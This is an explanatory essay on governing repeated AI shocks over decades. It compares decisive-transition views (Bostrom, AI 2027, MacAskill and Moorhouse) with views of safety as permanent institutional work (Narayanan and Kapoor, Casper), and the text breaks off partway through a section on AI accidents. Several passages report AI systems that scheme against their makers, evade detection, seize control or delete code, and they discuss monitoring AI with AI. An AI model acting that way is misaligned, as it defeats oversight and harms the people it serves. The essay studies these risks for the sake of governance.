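# Governing a Long Period of AI-Driven Instability

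## What a long period of AI-driven instability means

In a long period of AI-driven instability, artificial intelligence disrupts society repeatedly over decades, through events such as cyberattacks, sudden unemployment and military accidents. None of these disruptions is final, and governments, companies and international bodies have to keep working throughout. Much planning for advanced AI instead treats such disruptions as leading up to one decisive transition, in which people build systems far more capable than themselves, the change goes well or badly, and the outcome is then largely fixed. No academic field goes by the name of AI-driven instability, and the relevant research is spread across AI governance, disaster studies, humanitarian aid, emergency law and arms control.

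How does governance change if AI disruption comes as many shocks over decades rather than as one event? The following sequence is an illustration, not a forecast. In year 2, criminals use AI to find flaws in the software of hospitals and regional banks, which then run on paper for five weeks. In year 9, firms cut a large part of their clerical and accounting staff within eighteen months, and unemployment funds run out of money. In year 17, two nuclear powers misread each other's automated air defences and spend nine days on alert before standing down. In year 26, developers release a new generation of AI systems that passes all of regulators' safety tests, because regulators wrote them for systems that worked differently.

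Nobody in this story loses everything in any one year, but each event changes the conditions for the next. The government that emptied its contingency fund in year 2 has less to offer laid-off accountants in year 9. Angry voters then elect a parliament that cuts the agency whose engineers might have explained the air-defence software in year 17. Someone planning for a single emergency mostly needs to know whether society gets through it, but planning for the whole sequence also requires knowing what condition the institutions will be in afterwards and who will still be working there in year 26.

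### Shocks, recovery and adaptation

A shock is a disruption large enough to overload the normal working of an institution, market or public service, such as one that forces every hospital to use paper records for five weeks. A data breach that one hospital's IT staff can fix within days is too small to count. Recovery time is how long a system takes to regain its earlier capacity after a shock, and it often depends on some other system. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012. The airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline employees from getting to work. In a long series of shocks, recovery time matters as much as the size of the shocks. If shocks come every five years and a service needs seven to recover, the service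 will still be weakened when the second shock hits and weaker still when the third does, even if the shocks never get worse.

Resilience is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. For cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues list multi-factor authentication as a way to resist. Dividing a network into segments helps absorb an attack that gets through, since operators can shut off the infected part while backup systems handle the critical work. Offline backups allow recovery without paying a ransom, and reporting the incident to a qualified body helps others adapt.

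*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for measuring how ready a country is for AI risks, divides the concept differently. It separates coping capacity (responding and recovering right after a shock) from adaptive capacity (adjusting over the medium and long term). It points to a tension between the two, because coping preserves the existing system while adapting may mean replacing it. For example, a government that restores the same vulnerable payment system after every attack is coping well but hardly adapting. Both capacities are hard to measure. When Gandhi and colleagues tried their framework on Australia, they found areas to strengthen, such as stockpiles for health emergencies, but they could not easily judge whether the country's resilience was adequate because there was no agreed standard to compare it with. Bengio and colleagues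 also found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI-related harms specifically.

Societal adaptation is a narrower idea. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines it as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, taking as given that the capability exists and how far it has spread. The paper describes harm as arising in five stages, in which developers build a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Adaptation acts on the last three. In spear phishing, for example, a criminal sends fraudulent messages tailored to particular employees. Their company can reduce the harm without changing the AI model. It can help avoid the attack by making staff contact details harder to find, and defend itself by training staff and limiting who may open sensitive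 files. It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that a stolen archive is worth less to a buyer.

Societies have done this before. In Britain, for example, speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths. The case for doing it with AI gets stronger over time. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs keep falling for thirty years, controls that depend on watching a handful of developers will cover less and less of the danger.

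Adaptive governance means designing rules and institutions from the start to be monitored, tested and revised as conditions change. In the illustration, a regulator with fixed safety tests would be stuck in year 26 until parliament passed a new law, whereas an adaptive regulator would already have the authority and budget to check every year whether its tests still caught anything. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar process for resilience measures, in which officials forecast a harm, pilot a response, evaluate it, and measure results after deployment.

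### Three meanings of "long"

People who agree that AI's disruption will be long can still have quite different things in mind.

One view is that AI will change society slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject scenarios of sudden takeoff. They compare the present to the dawn of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been useful to prepare for an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. In a later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that AI's economic effects come slowly because firms have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation before a new capability changes much. If that is right, governments have time to watch, legislate and correct their mistakes, and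 ordinary politics will mostly be enough.

"Long" can also mean repeated fast changes, as in the thirty-year illustration. Each shock is quick and only the series is long, so spare capacity and fast recovery matter most. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a similar episode on the early internet, when self-spreading malware gave attackers the advantage for a while and fifteen-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. Defenders caught up through better patching, automated testing and payments to people who reported flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan also complicate the picture of slow change by pointing out that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. An AI-aided attack could therefore disrupt a hospital network within a week, even if AI takes a decade to spread through accounting departments.

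When fast shocks outpace recovery for long enough, they cause a protracted crisis, an emergency lasting years or decades in which institutions are too weak to restore normal conditions. The term comes from humanitarian work. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has used it for places where a large part of the population remains acutely vulnerable to death, disease and the loss of livelihoods for a long time. Yemen and Afghanistan are current examples.

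Another kind of danger never ends. The MIT researcher Stephen Casper uses nuclear weapons as the model for it in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025). Engineers have all but solved the technical problem, since nuclear technology reliably produces energy or destroys cities when its users want it to, but humanity remains in danger of nuclear war for institutional reasons. An agency that guards against this kind of danger therefore cannot have a closing date.

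Two kinds of risk are at stake here, which philosophers call state risk and transition risk (or step risk). State risk is danger that recurs for as long as a condition lasts, so it grows with the time spent in that condition. The EA Forum reference entry *State vs. step risk*, which credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example of asteroids. Without a way to deflect them, a collision by 2030 is more likely than a collision by 2029. Transition risk comes from passing through a change once, and it ends when the change is complete. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, illustrates both with a patient who has severe heart disease. The patient runs a small risk of dying every day that the illness goes untreated, and a much larger, one-time risk during surgery.

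The label matters because with a state risk there is always some reason to get out of the condition sooner, whereas with a transition risk it may be better to hurry or to wait, depending on the case. The EA Forum entry describes AI as perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk, but Casper's comparison with nuclear weapons makes it look much more like a state risk. AI could well be both, if each new generation of systems brings a risky transition and leaves a lasting danger behind.

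Instability can also end badly, in lock-in, where an arrangement of power or values becomes practically impossible to reverse. In an interview with Andy Fitch about the book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord described a "world in chains", where a totalitarian regime has gained global power and humanity may never get out. Such a world might be very stable, which is a reason to be careful about measures meant to end the shocks no matter what else is lost.

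### One-time and standing efforts

A government that expects one decisive emergency can reasonably spend its reserves, rule by exceptional powers and work its staff to exhaustion, because afterwards it will either have time to rebuild or not need to. The same conduct is ruinous if another emergency comes four years later. A long-running effort therefore has to renew what it uses up, especially money, people, public consent and knowledge.

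Food aid shows how funding and information can both decline during a long crisis. The Global Report on Food Crises counted 266 million acutely food-insecure people in 47 countries and territories in 2025. The need was largely predictable, since 33 of those countries had appeared in every edition since 2016. Yet humanitarian funding for food fell that year to its lowest level since 2016, according to the Food Security Portal's *Recurring shocks and persistent structural vulnerabilities are making food crises more protracted* (2026). UN Geneva (2026) reported that fewer countries could produce reliable food-security assessments than at any time in a decade. Eighteen countries and territories lacked comparable data, among them Burkina Faso, the Republic of Congo and Ethiopia, where more than 27 million people had needed urgent help the year before. World Food Program USA's *Acute food insecurity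 and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* (2026) notes that the worldwide total fell from the previous year partly because these people were no longer counted. Reported AI incidents could likewise fall because a regulator had lost the staff who record them, even if the actual number of incidents had not fallen.

Spending on resilience to AI still looks more like initial funding than a standing budget. Seed grants can start a project, but they don't pay its staff 15 years later. Bengio and colleagues list seed grants from the UK AI Security Institute of up to £200,000 each, £4 million in all, and a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged far more, $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes that money is meant to support.

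The workforce indicators that Gandhi and colleagues propose show the difference between coping and adaptive capacity. For coping capacity, they would count the cybersecurity professionals a country has now. For adaptive capacity, they would look at the training pipeline for future professionals. A country can score well on coping capacity for years while its supply of trainees runs out.

Consent is harder to measure, and exceptional government powers bear on it. Kapoor and Narayanan call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. They worry that because AI will not be the last powerful digital technology with both civilian and harmful uses, a government that answers each one with special powers will end up holding those powers permanently.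 The alternative is resilience, but they concede that the US government has been slow to fund it or coordinate it across agencies, which is partly why swift executive action looks attractive.

Planning for a long period of instability can also be the wrong choice. If one transition settles the outcome, an agency that saved half its budget for year 20 will have held back money when it was most needed.

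### Where the three main views part

Writers such as Bostrom and Ord treat the arrival of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as a transition whose outcome would determine most of what happens afterward. Casper holds that AI safety is permanent institutional work that continues through a series of developments and never reaches a final success. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that smaller disruptions could accumulate and weaken a society's resilience until a modest trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from.

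People disagree about how long the instability would last. One reader who replied to Casper's essay expected a pivotal period of "at most a few decades", after which far more capable successors would handle the coordination problems that now look permanent. A few decades is still a long time to keep an agency funded and staffed. So even some people who believe in a decisive transition may need institutions that last for decades, though perhaps not forever.

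They also differ over recovery. Globalnyt's *FAO/WFP* (2010) quotes the heads of the FAO and the World Food Programme as writing that recovery from protracted crises "may become progressively more difficult over time". Kasirzadeh fears something similar. But the internet's defenders came out of the years of self-spreading malware with better tools, and it is not obvious which case AI will resemble.

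Whether institutions learn depends partly on the size of the shocks. Ord told Fitch that humanity has done well by trial and error, but that an existential catastrophe leaves no second try. Casper's programme of government capacity, transparency and disaster preparedness is more promising if early failures are survivable and resemble the later, larger ones closely enough for the lessons to apply.

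The last disagreement is over whether rivals can keep cooperating through repeated crises. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an inspection agency and decades of diplomacy, even though governments could limit who obtained the weapons by controlling enriched uranium, which is scarce. Kapoor and Narayanan see no similar physical bottleneck for AI and expect hostile states to match leading capabilities within months. An agreement between rivals would then have to survive each new generation of systems, as well as crises like the one in year 17, which give each side new reason to suspect the other.

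## The case that one transition decides the outcome

The case for planning around one decisive period goes back to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that humanity's survival would depend more on a machine far more intelligent than itself than on its own actions, just as gorillas' survival now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Humans have the advantage of moving first, because they build the machine and choose its starting conditions, but they may not be able to correct a bad choice.

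In Bostrom's model, which *Superintelligence 6* summarises for an online reading group, machine intelligence passes the human level and later reaches a crossover, after which most of its improvement comes from the AI itself. The transition from human-level AI to superintelligence could take decades or centuries, months or years, or as little as minutes. Only the slowest transition would give governments time to hold several elections and negotiate a treaty. In a faster one, the leading project might gain enough of an advantage to dominate the world and become a singleton, which *Superintelligence 8* describes as internally coordinated and without opponents.

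The argument has four steps. First, AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Second, progress that would have taken many decades happens in a few years. Third, whoever holds power at the end of those years, human or machine, can make that position permanent. Fourth, later institutions inherit the result and can't change it. The conclusion needs every step, so it is less certain than any one of them. If each of the first three has a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of all three is about one in three, which would still justify a great deal of preparation.

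### AI research that speeds itself up

The first two steps rest on arithmetic set out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The paper estimated in early 2025 that the cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5 times a year. Together, those trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AIs do only a small share of it, but once they contribute as much as humans do, the total starts to grow at nearly the AI rate.

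Extra researchers bring diminishing returns, because the easier discoveries run out and people working in parallel get in each other's way. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that to fit a century of technological progress into a decade, research effort would have to nearly double every year, reaching about 600 times its starting level. In their conservative case, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after matching the human total, or about ten million-fold in ten years. Even when they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, to allow for scarce laboratory equipment and experiments that can't be sped up, such as drug trials, the conservative case exceeds it about a thousand times over. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, unless countries agree to slow down.

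The allowance for slow experiments is a rough guess, and a lot depends on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the average across fields matters, so fast progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for a lack of progress in medicine. But a century of progress in mathematics would disrupt a labour ministry much less than a century of progress in robotics.

AI progress could also speed itself up, if better AI finds better algorithms, which produce better AI. Suppose AI software takes a year to double in performance, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Then all the physically possible doublings fit into four years. If each doubling instead takes a third longer than the last, progress slows. The outcome depends on whether doubling research effort at least doubles software performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate roughly even odds of an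 accelerating loop.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), published by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, presents the argument as a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that trains its AIs mainly to do AI research. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a system that together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Its research on algorithms speeds up only fourfold, because computing power for experiments and many other inputs are still scarce. By September, a better system has raised the speedup to 50-fold, and superintelligence arrives in December.

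OpenBrain can't be sure what goals its systems have. Training mostly rewards them for succeeding at difficult tasks, and it can't distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest, except on a narrow range of checkable questions. The September system develops goals of its own and schemes against the company. In an EA Forum post, Rodriguez and Cox summarise the scenario's two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought events after 2026 could go up to about five times slower or faster than in the scenario. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

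### One transition, many emergencies

A historian writing centuries later might treat all of this as one event, but the people running institutions at the time would face a series of shocks. The following table lists the shocks they face over nine months in *AI 2027*.

| Months in the scenario | Speed-up of research on algorithms | What institutions have to deal with |
|---|---|---|
| January–February 2027 | 3× | An AI that may be able to copy itself and evade detection; Chinese spies steal it, the US answers with cyberattacks, and both sides move forces around Taiwan |
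| March–April 2027 | 4× | Fully automated coding at OpenBrain, by a system whose honesty nobody can confirm |
| June–July 2027 | 10× | A cheap public model that nearly ends the hiring of new programmers; in tests, a modified version gives amateurs effective help with bioweapons |
| August 2027 | 25× | Pentagon plans for attacks on Chinese data centres, and a separate plan in case an AI escapes control |
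| September 2027 | 50× | An AI that does research better than any human and works against its makers |

Any one of these disruptions could keep a government busy for years. In this scenario they come every month or two, so no ministry gets back to normal before the next one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point by imagining that the discoveries and events of 1925 to 2025 had all happened in the ten years after 1925. About 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a quite different and much riskier course. An AI-driven decade would be harder still in one respect, because technology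 would speed up while people did not. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare it to living through a century of ordinary technological change while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a wide range of problems to arrive in such a decade. AI systems or people who command automated armies might seize control. Laboratories could produce new pathogens, and factories could build swarms of insect-sized armed drones. Governments would have to decide whether digital minds have rights, who may claim resources in space, and how to share enormous new wealth. AI-written persuasion would make it harder for the public to judge any of these issues. They add that most of the important developments may be ones nobody has thought of yet.

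MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore reject a common belief among people who expect superintelligence, that everything depends on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend). On this view, an aligned superintelligence could handle the other problems later. They agree that some work can wait, such as searching by hand for new drugs. But a group could seize a country with AI of only intermediate ability, and that group might then control any superintelligence built afterwards. Some opportunities also expire. Once either the United States or China has won, it has little reason to share the world's future resources, but while neither knows who will lead, each should prefer a guaranteed fifth of those resources to a one-in-five chance of all of them.

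### Why the turbulence would stop

None of this shows that the outcome would last. Empires that looked permanent have collapsed because rulers died, their heirs wanted different things, officials switched sides or rivals invaded. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, could remove these sources of change.

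The argument starts with how a regime could preserve its values. The text of a written constitution stays the same, but each generation of judges interprets it differently. With AGI, a regime could store a detailed specification of its goals along with a mind to interpret them. Digital copies can be exact, error correction can repair damaged ones, and keeping copies in many places can protect against a disaster in any one of them.

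AI systems could then carry out those goals. An institution staffed by them would have no ageing leaders or succession crises. If its current systems seemed to have drifted from the founders' goals, the institution could compare them with the stored originals and replace them. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how this could work for a dictator. Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who might desert, and loyal machines serving as soldiers and police would remove that dependence.

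The last requirement is security from outside threats. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate opposition by intelligent beings could still bring down such an institution. If it faced no rival able to do that, they think it could competently pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Under those conditions the shocks could stop, because one authority would control the technologies and armies that had been causing them. A regulator founded in year 20 would work within limits that somebody else had set in year 3. The authority need not be a tyrant, since MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that major powers might agree on a world government to manage rapid change, and that its constitution could then last for an extremely long time. Two countries could also build AIs that enforce a treaty between them even after both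 regret it.

Finnveden and colleagues argue only that lock-in would be technically feasible. For it to happen, somebody has to want it, align AI systems well enough that their loyalty never fails, and reach a position nobody else can challenge. The third condition is the most disputed.

### Whether anyone could keep the lead

The main objection is that power is hard to monopolise and technology spreads. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not come to rule the world. AI seems to spread faster than bombs did, since the cost of matching a given model falls quickly and a thief can copy the model. Even in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's competitors start only three to nine months behind.

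Defenders of the decisive-transition view reply that superhuman systems would make a short lead matter far more. In August 2027 of the scenario, China is two months behind, but at OpenBrain's speed, two months of work equals about four years of ordinary research on algorithms. Stealing a model doesn't close the gap, because China has too little computing power to make full use of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a leader could turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one by claiming resources in space or by building robot factories that build more factories, with output doubling every few years or even months.

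But the same speed brings the leader to the limits of its research sooner. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that if ordinary research on a technique would hit diminishing returns after five to ten years, research going 100 times as fast would hit them within about 18 to 37 days. A rival a few months behind could then catch up while the leader was stuck. To stay ahead, the leader would have to use its lead to build factories and weapons before the rival caught up. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the first stage of the robot build-up to be fairly gradual because it needs human workers, and during that stage a frightened rival could still bomb the data centres. So a faster takeoff makes lock-in more plausible, but I don't think it guarantees it.

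Another doubt is whether the danger would appear suddenly. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, considers *AI 2027* more realistic than stories in which a single AI abruptly escapes, but less likely than it once seemed. When current models misbehave, the misbehavior is usually connected to their task, such as following the letter of an instruction while ignoring its purpose. As long as that holds, one AI can monitor another with little risk of collusion. The essay does not rule out that more capable systems will start hiding goals of their own, but it predicts warning signs first. Those signs would give governments a chance to act partway through the transition, if they had prepared a response.

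### Concentrating effort now, and the case for a halt

If the outcome depends on a few years, work done before or during them matters much more than work done later. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to remove the rules that keep civil servants from using the best AI models, and to agree in advance on a trigger that marks the start of the explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. They think much of this has to begin early, because treaties take years to negotiate and politicians serve for years at a time.

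Preparing for a sudden explosion might make sense even for people who think it unlikely, because the stakes would be so high and few others would be ready. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) finds this argument weak. AI systems already seem close to being able to transform parts of the economy and how people make decisions, so the world may look very different by the time AGI arrives. A plan built around today's institutions could be out of date by then.

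The strictest policy is to stop developing frontier AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that countries first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work. Controls on specialised chips would be a central part of it. Governments could then use it to impose a Halt, a worldwide moratorium that would last until researchers had good reason to believe they could continue safely. The Off Switch would be useful even to governments that haven't decided whether to halt, because without it they couldn't halt later.

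Barnett and Scher see no credible way for today's light-touch regulation to remain stable. They expect governments to step in as AI becomes militarily important. They also expect companies to release highly capable models that anyone can download, including people who want to make biological weapons. Investing in defences doesn't reassure them, because some weapons seem much easier to build than to defend against. The Windows on Theory essay is more hopeful about cybersecurity, where AI can find and fix flaws cheaply, but less sure about biology. The case against relying on resilience is therefore stronger for engineered pandemics than for cyberattacks.

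Barnett and Scher also reject a US government race for global control, which they rate as having a high risk of loss of control, war and harmful lock-in. A standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects would slow AI down, but only while each side could see what the other was building. The Halt gets their best ratings, with a medium risk of harmful lock-in and a low risk of everything else they rate. All of these ratings are judgments, and the Halt's assume that countries manage to put it in place, which they acknowledge would be difficult.

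The AI Futures Project now recommends something less strict. It calls its scenario *AI 2040* a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan relies on a verified slowdown in which companies in several countries advance gradually and disclose everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Kokotajlo told Axios that the plan was worth recommending even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

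MacAskill and Moorhouse also want to slow the fastest part of the transition, but they think speeding up algorithmic research now could help, because it would leave fewer improvements for AI systems to find all at once later. If a halt breaks down after chips and unused ideas have accumulated, development could restart faster than before. Barnett and Scher think the necessary safety research might take decades. Throughout that time, inspectors would have to track chips, and rival governments would have to keep renewing their commitment to the halt through changes of leadership and unrelated crises.

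## The case that AI safety is permanent institutional work

The inspectors in Barnett and Scher's plan could stop work once researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely. Other writers don't expect safety work to end, because they think AI will keep causing accidents, crimes and political conflicts for as long as people use it. In their view, safety depends on institutions that can keep dealing with these problems.

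They reach this conclusion for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will change society about as slowly as electricity did. Casper thinks the main danger lies with the people and governments who control AI, and that engineers can't fix this. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) expects AI accidents to become routine and asks which countries would fare best.

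### From a new method to a changed workplace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four steps from a breakthrough to its effects on society. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and firms, laws and habits adapt. Fast progress at one step doesn't guarantee fast progress at the next.

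Their main example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric generators barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers, which a better generator would not have done for them.

Where mistakes are dangerous, testing adds further delay. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. Self-driving cars have taken longer to test and improve. The program AlphaZero taught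 itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Cars also improve through repetition, by driving, collecting data and driving again, but this took over two decades because developers couldn't let them learn from unlimited crashes.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's economic effects to take decades. They thought this fit survey data from 2024, which showed that many Americans had tried generative AI but few used it for much of their working day. They think the effects would still take decades even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, quotes Narayanan as saying that the same would be true of AI systems that improve themselves.

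That directly answers the argument for a sudden transition. The answer works well for hospitals and factories, but less well for a company like the fictional OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, which uses its best systems mainly for its own research. Such a company has few customers to persuade and no hospital regulator to satisfy, so most of the usual delays don't apply.

Slow diffusion would give regulators time to act, and Narayanan and Kapoor think there are precedents for how to do it. American meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat operators once competed by cutting safety, until regulation made them bear the costs. The self-driving car company Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo and fell behind, partly because it lost its licence. When a car crashes, people can usually tell what failed, but researchers still dispute which harms social media feeds have caused, and regulators have been slow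 to respond. Some uses of AI will be more like cars and others more like feeds, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gives more reason for confidence about the first group.

The essay also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves secret capabilities and needs its own analysis. That is a large gap for anyone planning for decades of instability. In the thirty-year illustration, the theory would cover the bank software and the accountants, but not the two nuclear powers whose air defences misread each other.

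### Resilience before nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect experts to settle their disagreements about AI risk. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary by orders of magnitude, because forecasters have neither similar past events nor a precise model to work from. Governments should therefore prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions about AI behind them turn out to be wrong.

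Nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain a dangerous capability, fails that test in their view. It includes export controls on chips, licences for building powerful models, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The necessary knowledge is widespread and costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become harsher over time. Nonproliferation would also leave many businesses dependent on a few models, and an attacker who found a flaw in one could exploit everything that ran on it, as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country that had relied on keeping a model secret would have little other protection if it leaked.

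Training models to refuse harmful requests doesn't solve the problem of misuse. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email will advertise a product or help steal passwords, because that depends on what else the sender does. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences placed where attacks arrive, such as in email filters, web browsers and operating systems. For biological weapons, that means controlling the purchase of materials.

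Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups. The first protects society in general, for example by supporting the free press and fair labour markets. The second builds the ability to make good policy, through research funding, transparency rules and technical experts in government. The third deals with AI directly, through early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They expect these three groups to help whatever AI becomes. The fourth includes competition, open-weight releases and having several regulators instead of one. These measures would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, so Narayanan and Kapoor recommend them cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course.

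In their follow-up essay of May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan treat some interventions as more extraordinary than others. A measure needs stronger justification the more it acts before harm occurs, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses democratic procedure. They consider export controls on chips fairly modest, and voluntary testing before release even more so. Requiring a licence for every capable model would be far more extraordinary. By this standard, Barnett and Scher's worldwide halt is highly precautionary and restricts many people who have done no harm, though countries could adopt it democratically through treaties and legislation.

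Restrictions are mainly useful for gaining time. An adaptation buffer is the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous AI capability and its wide availability. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the leading models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. That is enough time to fix known flaws in a hospital's software if the staff and money are ready, but not to hire and train a security team from scratch.

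They cite encryption as a precedent. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a way into private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The case shows that governments can badly misjudge a technology with both good and bad uses. But encryption mainly protects its users, so we can learn little from it about a model that can help design a pathogen.

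The weakest part of the case is the US government's poor record on resilience, which Kapoor and Narayanan concede. Resilience needs new laws and many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a handful of companies, for instance under the Defense Production Act, which gives the executive special powers over industry. When the essay appeared, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides support, such as auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. A legislator may therefore have to choose between a flawed restriction that will take effect and a better programme that might never be enacted.

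### Safety without a finishing line

Casper starts from a question that AI safety researchers constantly ask one another, "What are your timelines?" The question presupposes a critical moment by which humanity will have succeeded or failed, and Casper doubts that there is one. If humanity survives highly capable AI, either one coalition will monopolise the technology or it will spread. Like other critics of the decisive-transition view, Casper expects it to spread, partly because existing institutions resist overthrow.

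If AI does spread, some of the people who develop it will almost certainly be malicious or reckless. An AI system that does exactly what its operator wants doesn't protect anyone from a bad operator. Casper argues that alignment could be enough for safety only if the people in control are reliably well-meaning and responsible, and if no catastrophe arises from complex interactions among systems that each work properly. Casper also asks how likely it is that an AI catastrophe would begin with people who were following the best safety practices of the time. Judging by past wars and engineering disasters, it's very unlikely.

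Nuclear weapons support the same point, since they work as intended and are still dangerous. Casper also suspects that AI companies like to present safety as a technical problem because their solution, building and aligning superintelligence themselves, would give them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic governments.

Casper's priorities are government capacity, transparency with accountability, and disaster preparedness. In the thirty-year illustration, capacity would mean keeping the engineers who could explain the air-defence software in year 17. Transparency would let regulators see how the new systems of year 26 worked before the regulators' old tests became useless. Preparedness would mean that hospital staff had practised working on paper before year 2.

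The researcher Steven Byrnes, who works mainly on technical alignment, objected in the comments that this work is necessary even if it isn't sufficient. Without it, he argued, more and more people would have a profitable recipe for building powerful systems that don't care whether humans live or die. He compared alignment to the strictest biological laboratories, which are still worthwhile even though some scientists study dangerous viruses under weaker precautions. In his view, some people have to invent good safety practices while others get people to follow them.

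Casper replied that alignment solutions are worth having, but AI companies give them more attention than their usefulness justifies. Casper also thought it more likely than not that current alignment methods were already good enough. The comparison with nuclear weapons depends on that judgment, because a warhead has no goals of its own. If engineers can't make AI reliably obedient, Casper's institutions would have to control the systems as well as the people who use them.

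In another objection, the reader who expected a pivotal period of a few decades at most argued that people could solve most coordination problems by being smarter, so systems much more capable than people would transform coordination. Casper answered that the real disagreement was over whether normal human institutions would inevitably lose control to some small regime, or ought to. Casper thought this unlikely and warned that such beliefs can justify harmful actions. The reader replied that this transformation didn't require a small regime, since the internet and the spread of democracy had already forced governments to change how they worked, and much smarter systems would do so again.

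Casper apologised for suggesting that the reader wanted humanity to lose control, but didn't address the claim that intelligence would solve coordination. The claim has some merit. AIs that enforce a treaty between two countries, as MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, would remove one common reason for breaking agreements, the fear that the other side will cheat first. But some conflicts come from incompatible goals rather than misunderstanding or mistrust. Two governments that want the same island may understand each other perfectly, and better advisers might only make each more effective at pursuing it.

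### Accidents and the long race

Jackson cares more about the harm accidents cause than about who is to blame. Jackson borrows sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, and expects AI agents, programs that act on their own, to make accidents more common. Agents have already deleted companies' code and leaked sensitive information. In a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that use AI, only one in five had mature rules for autonomous agents.

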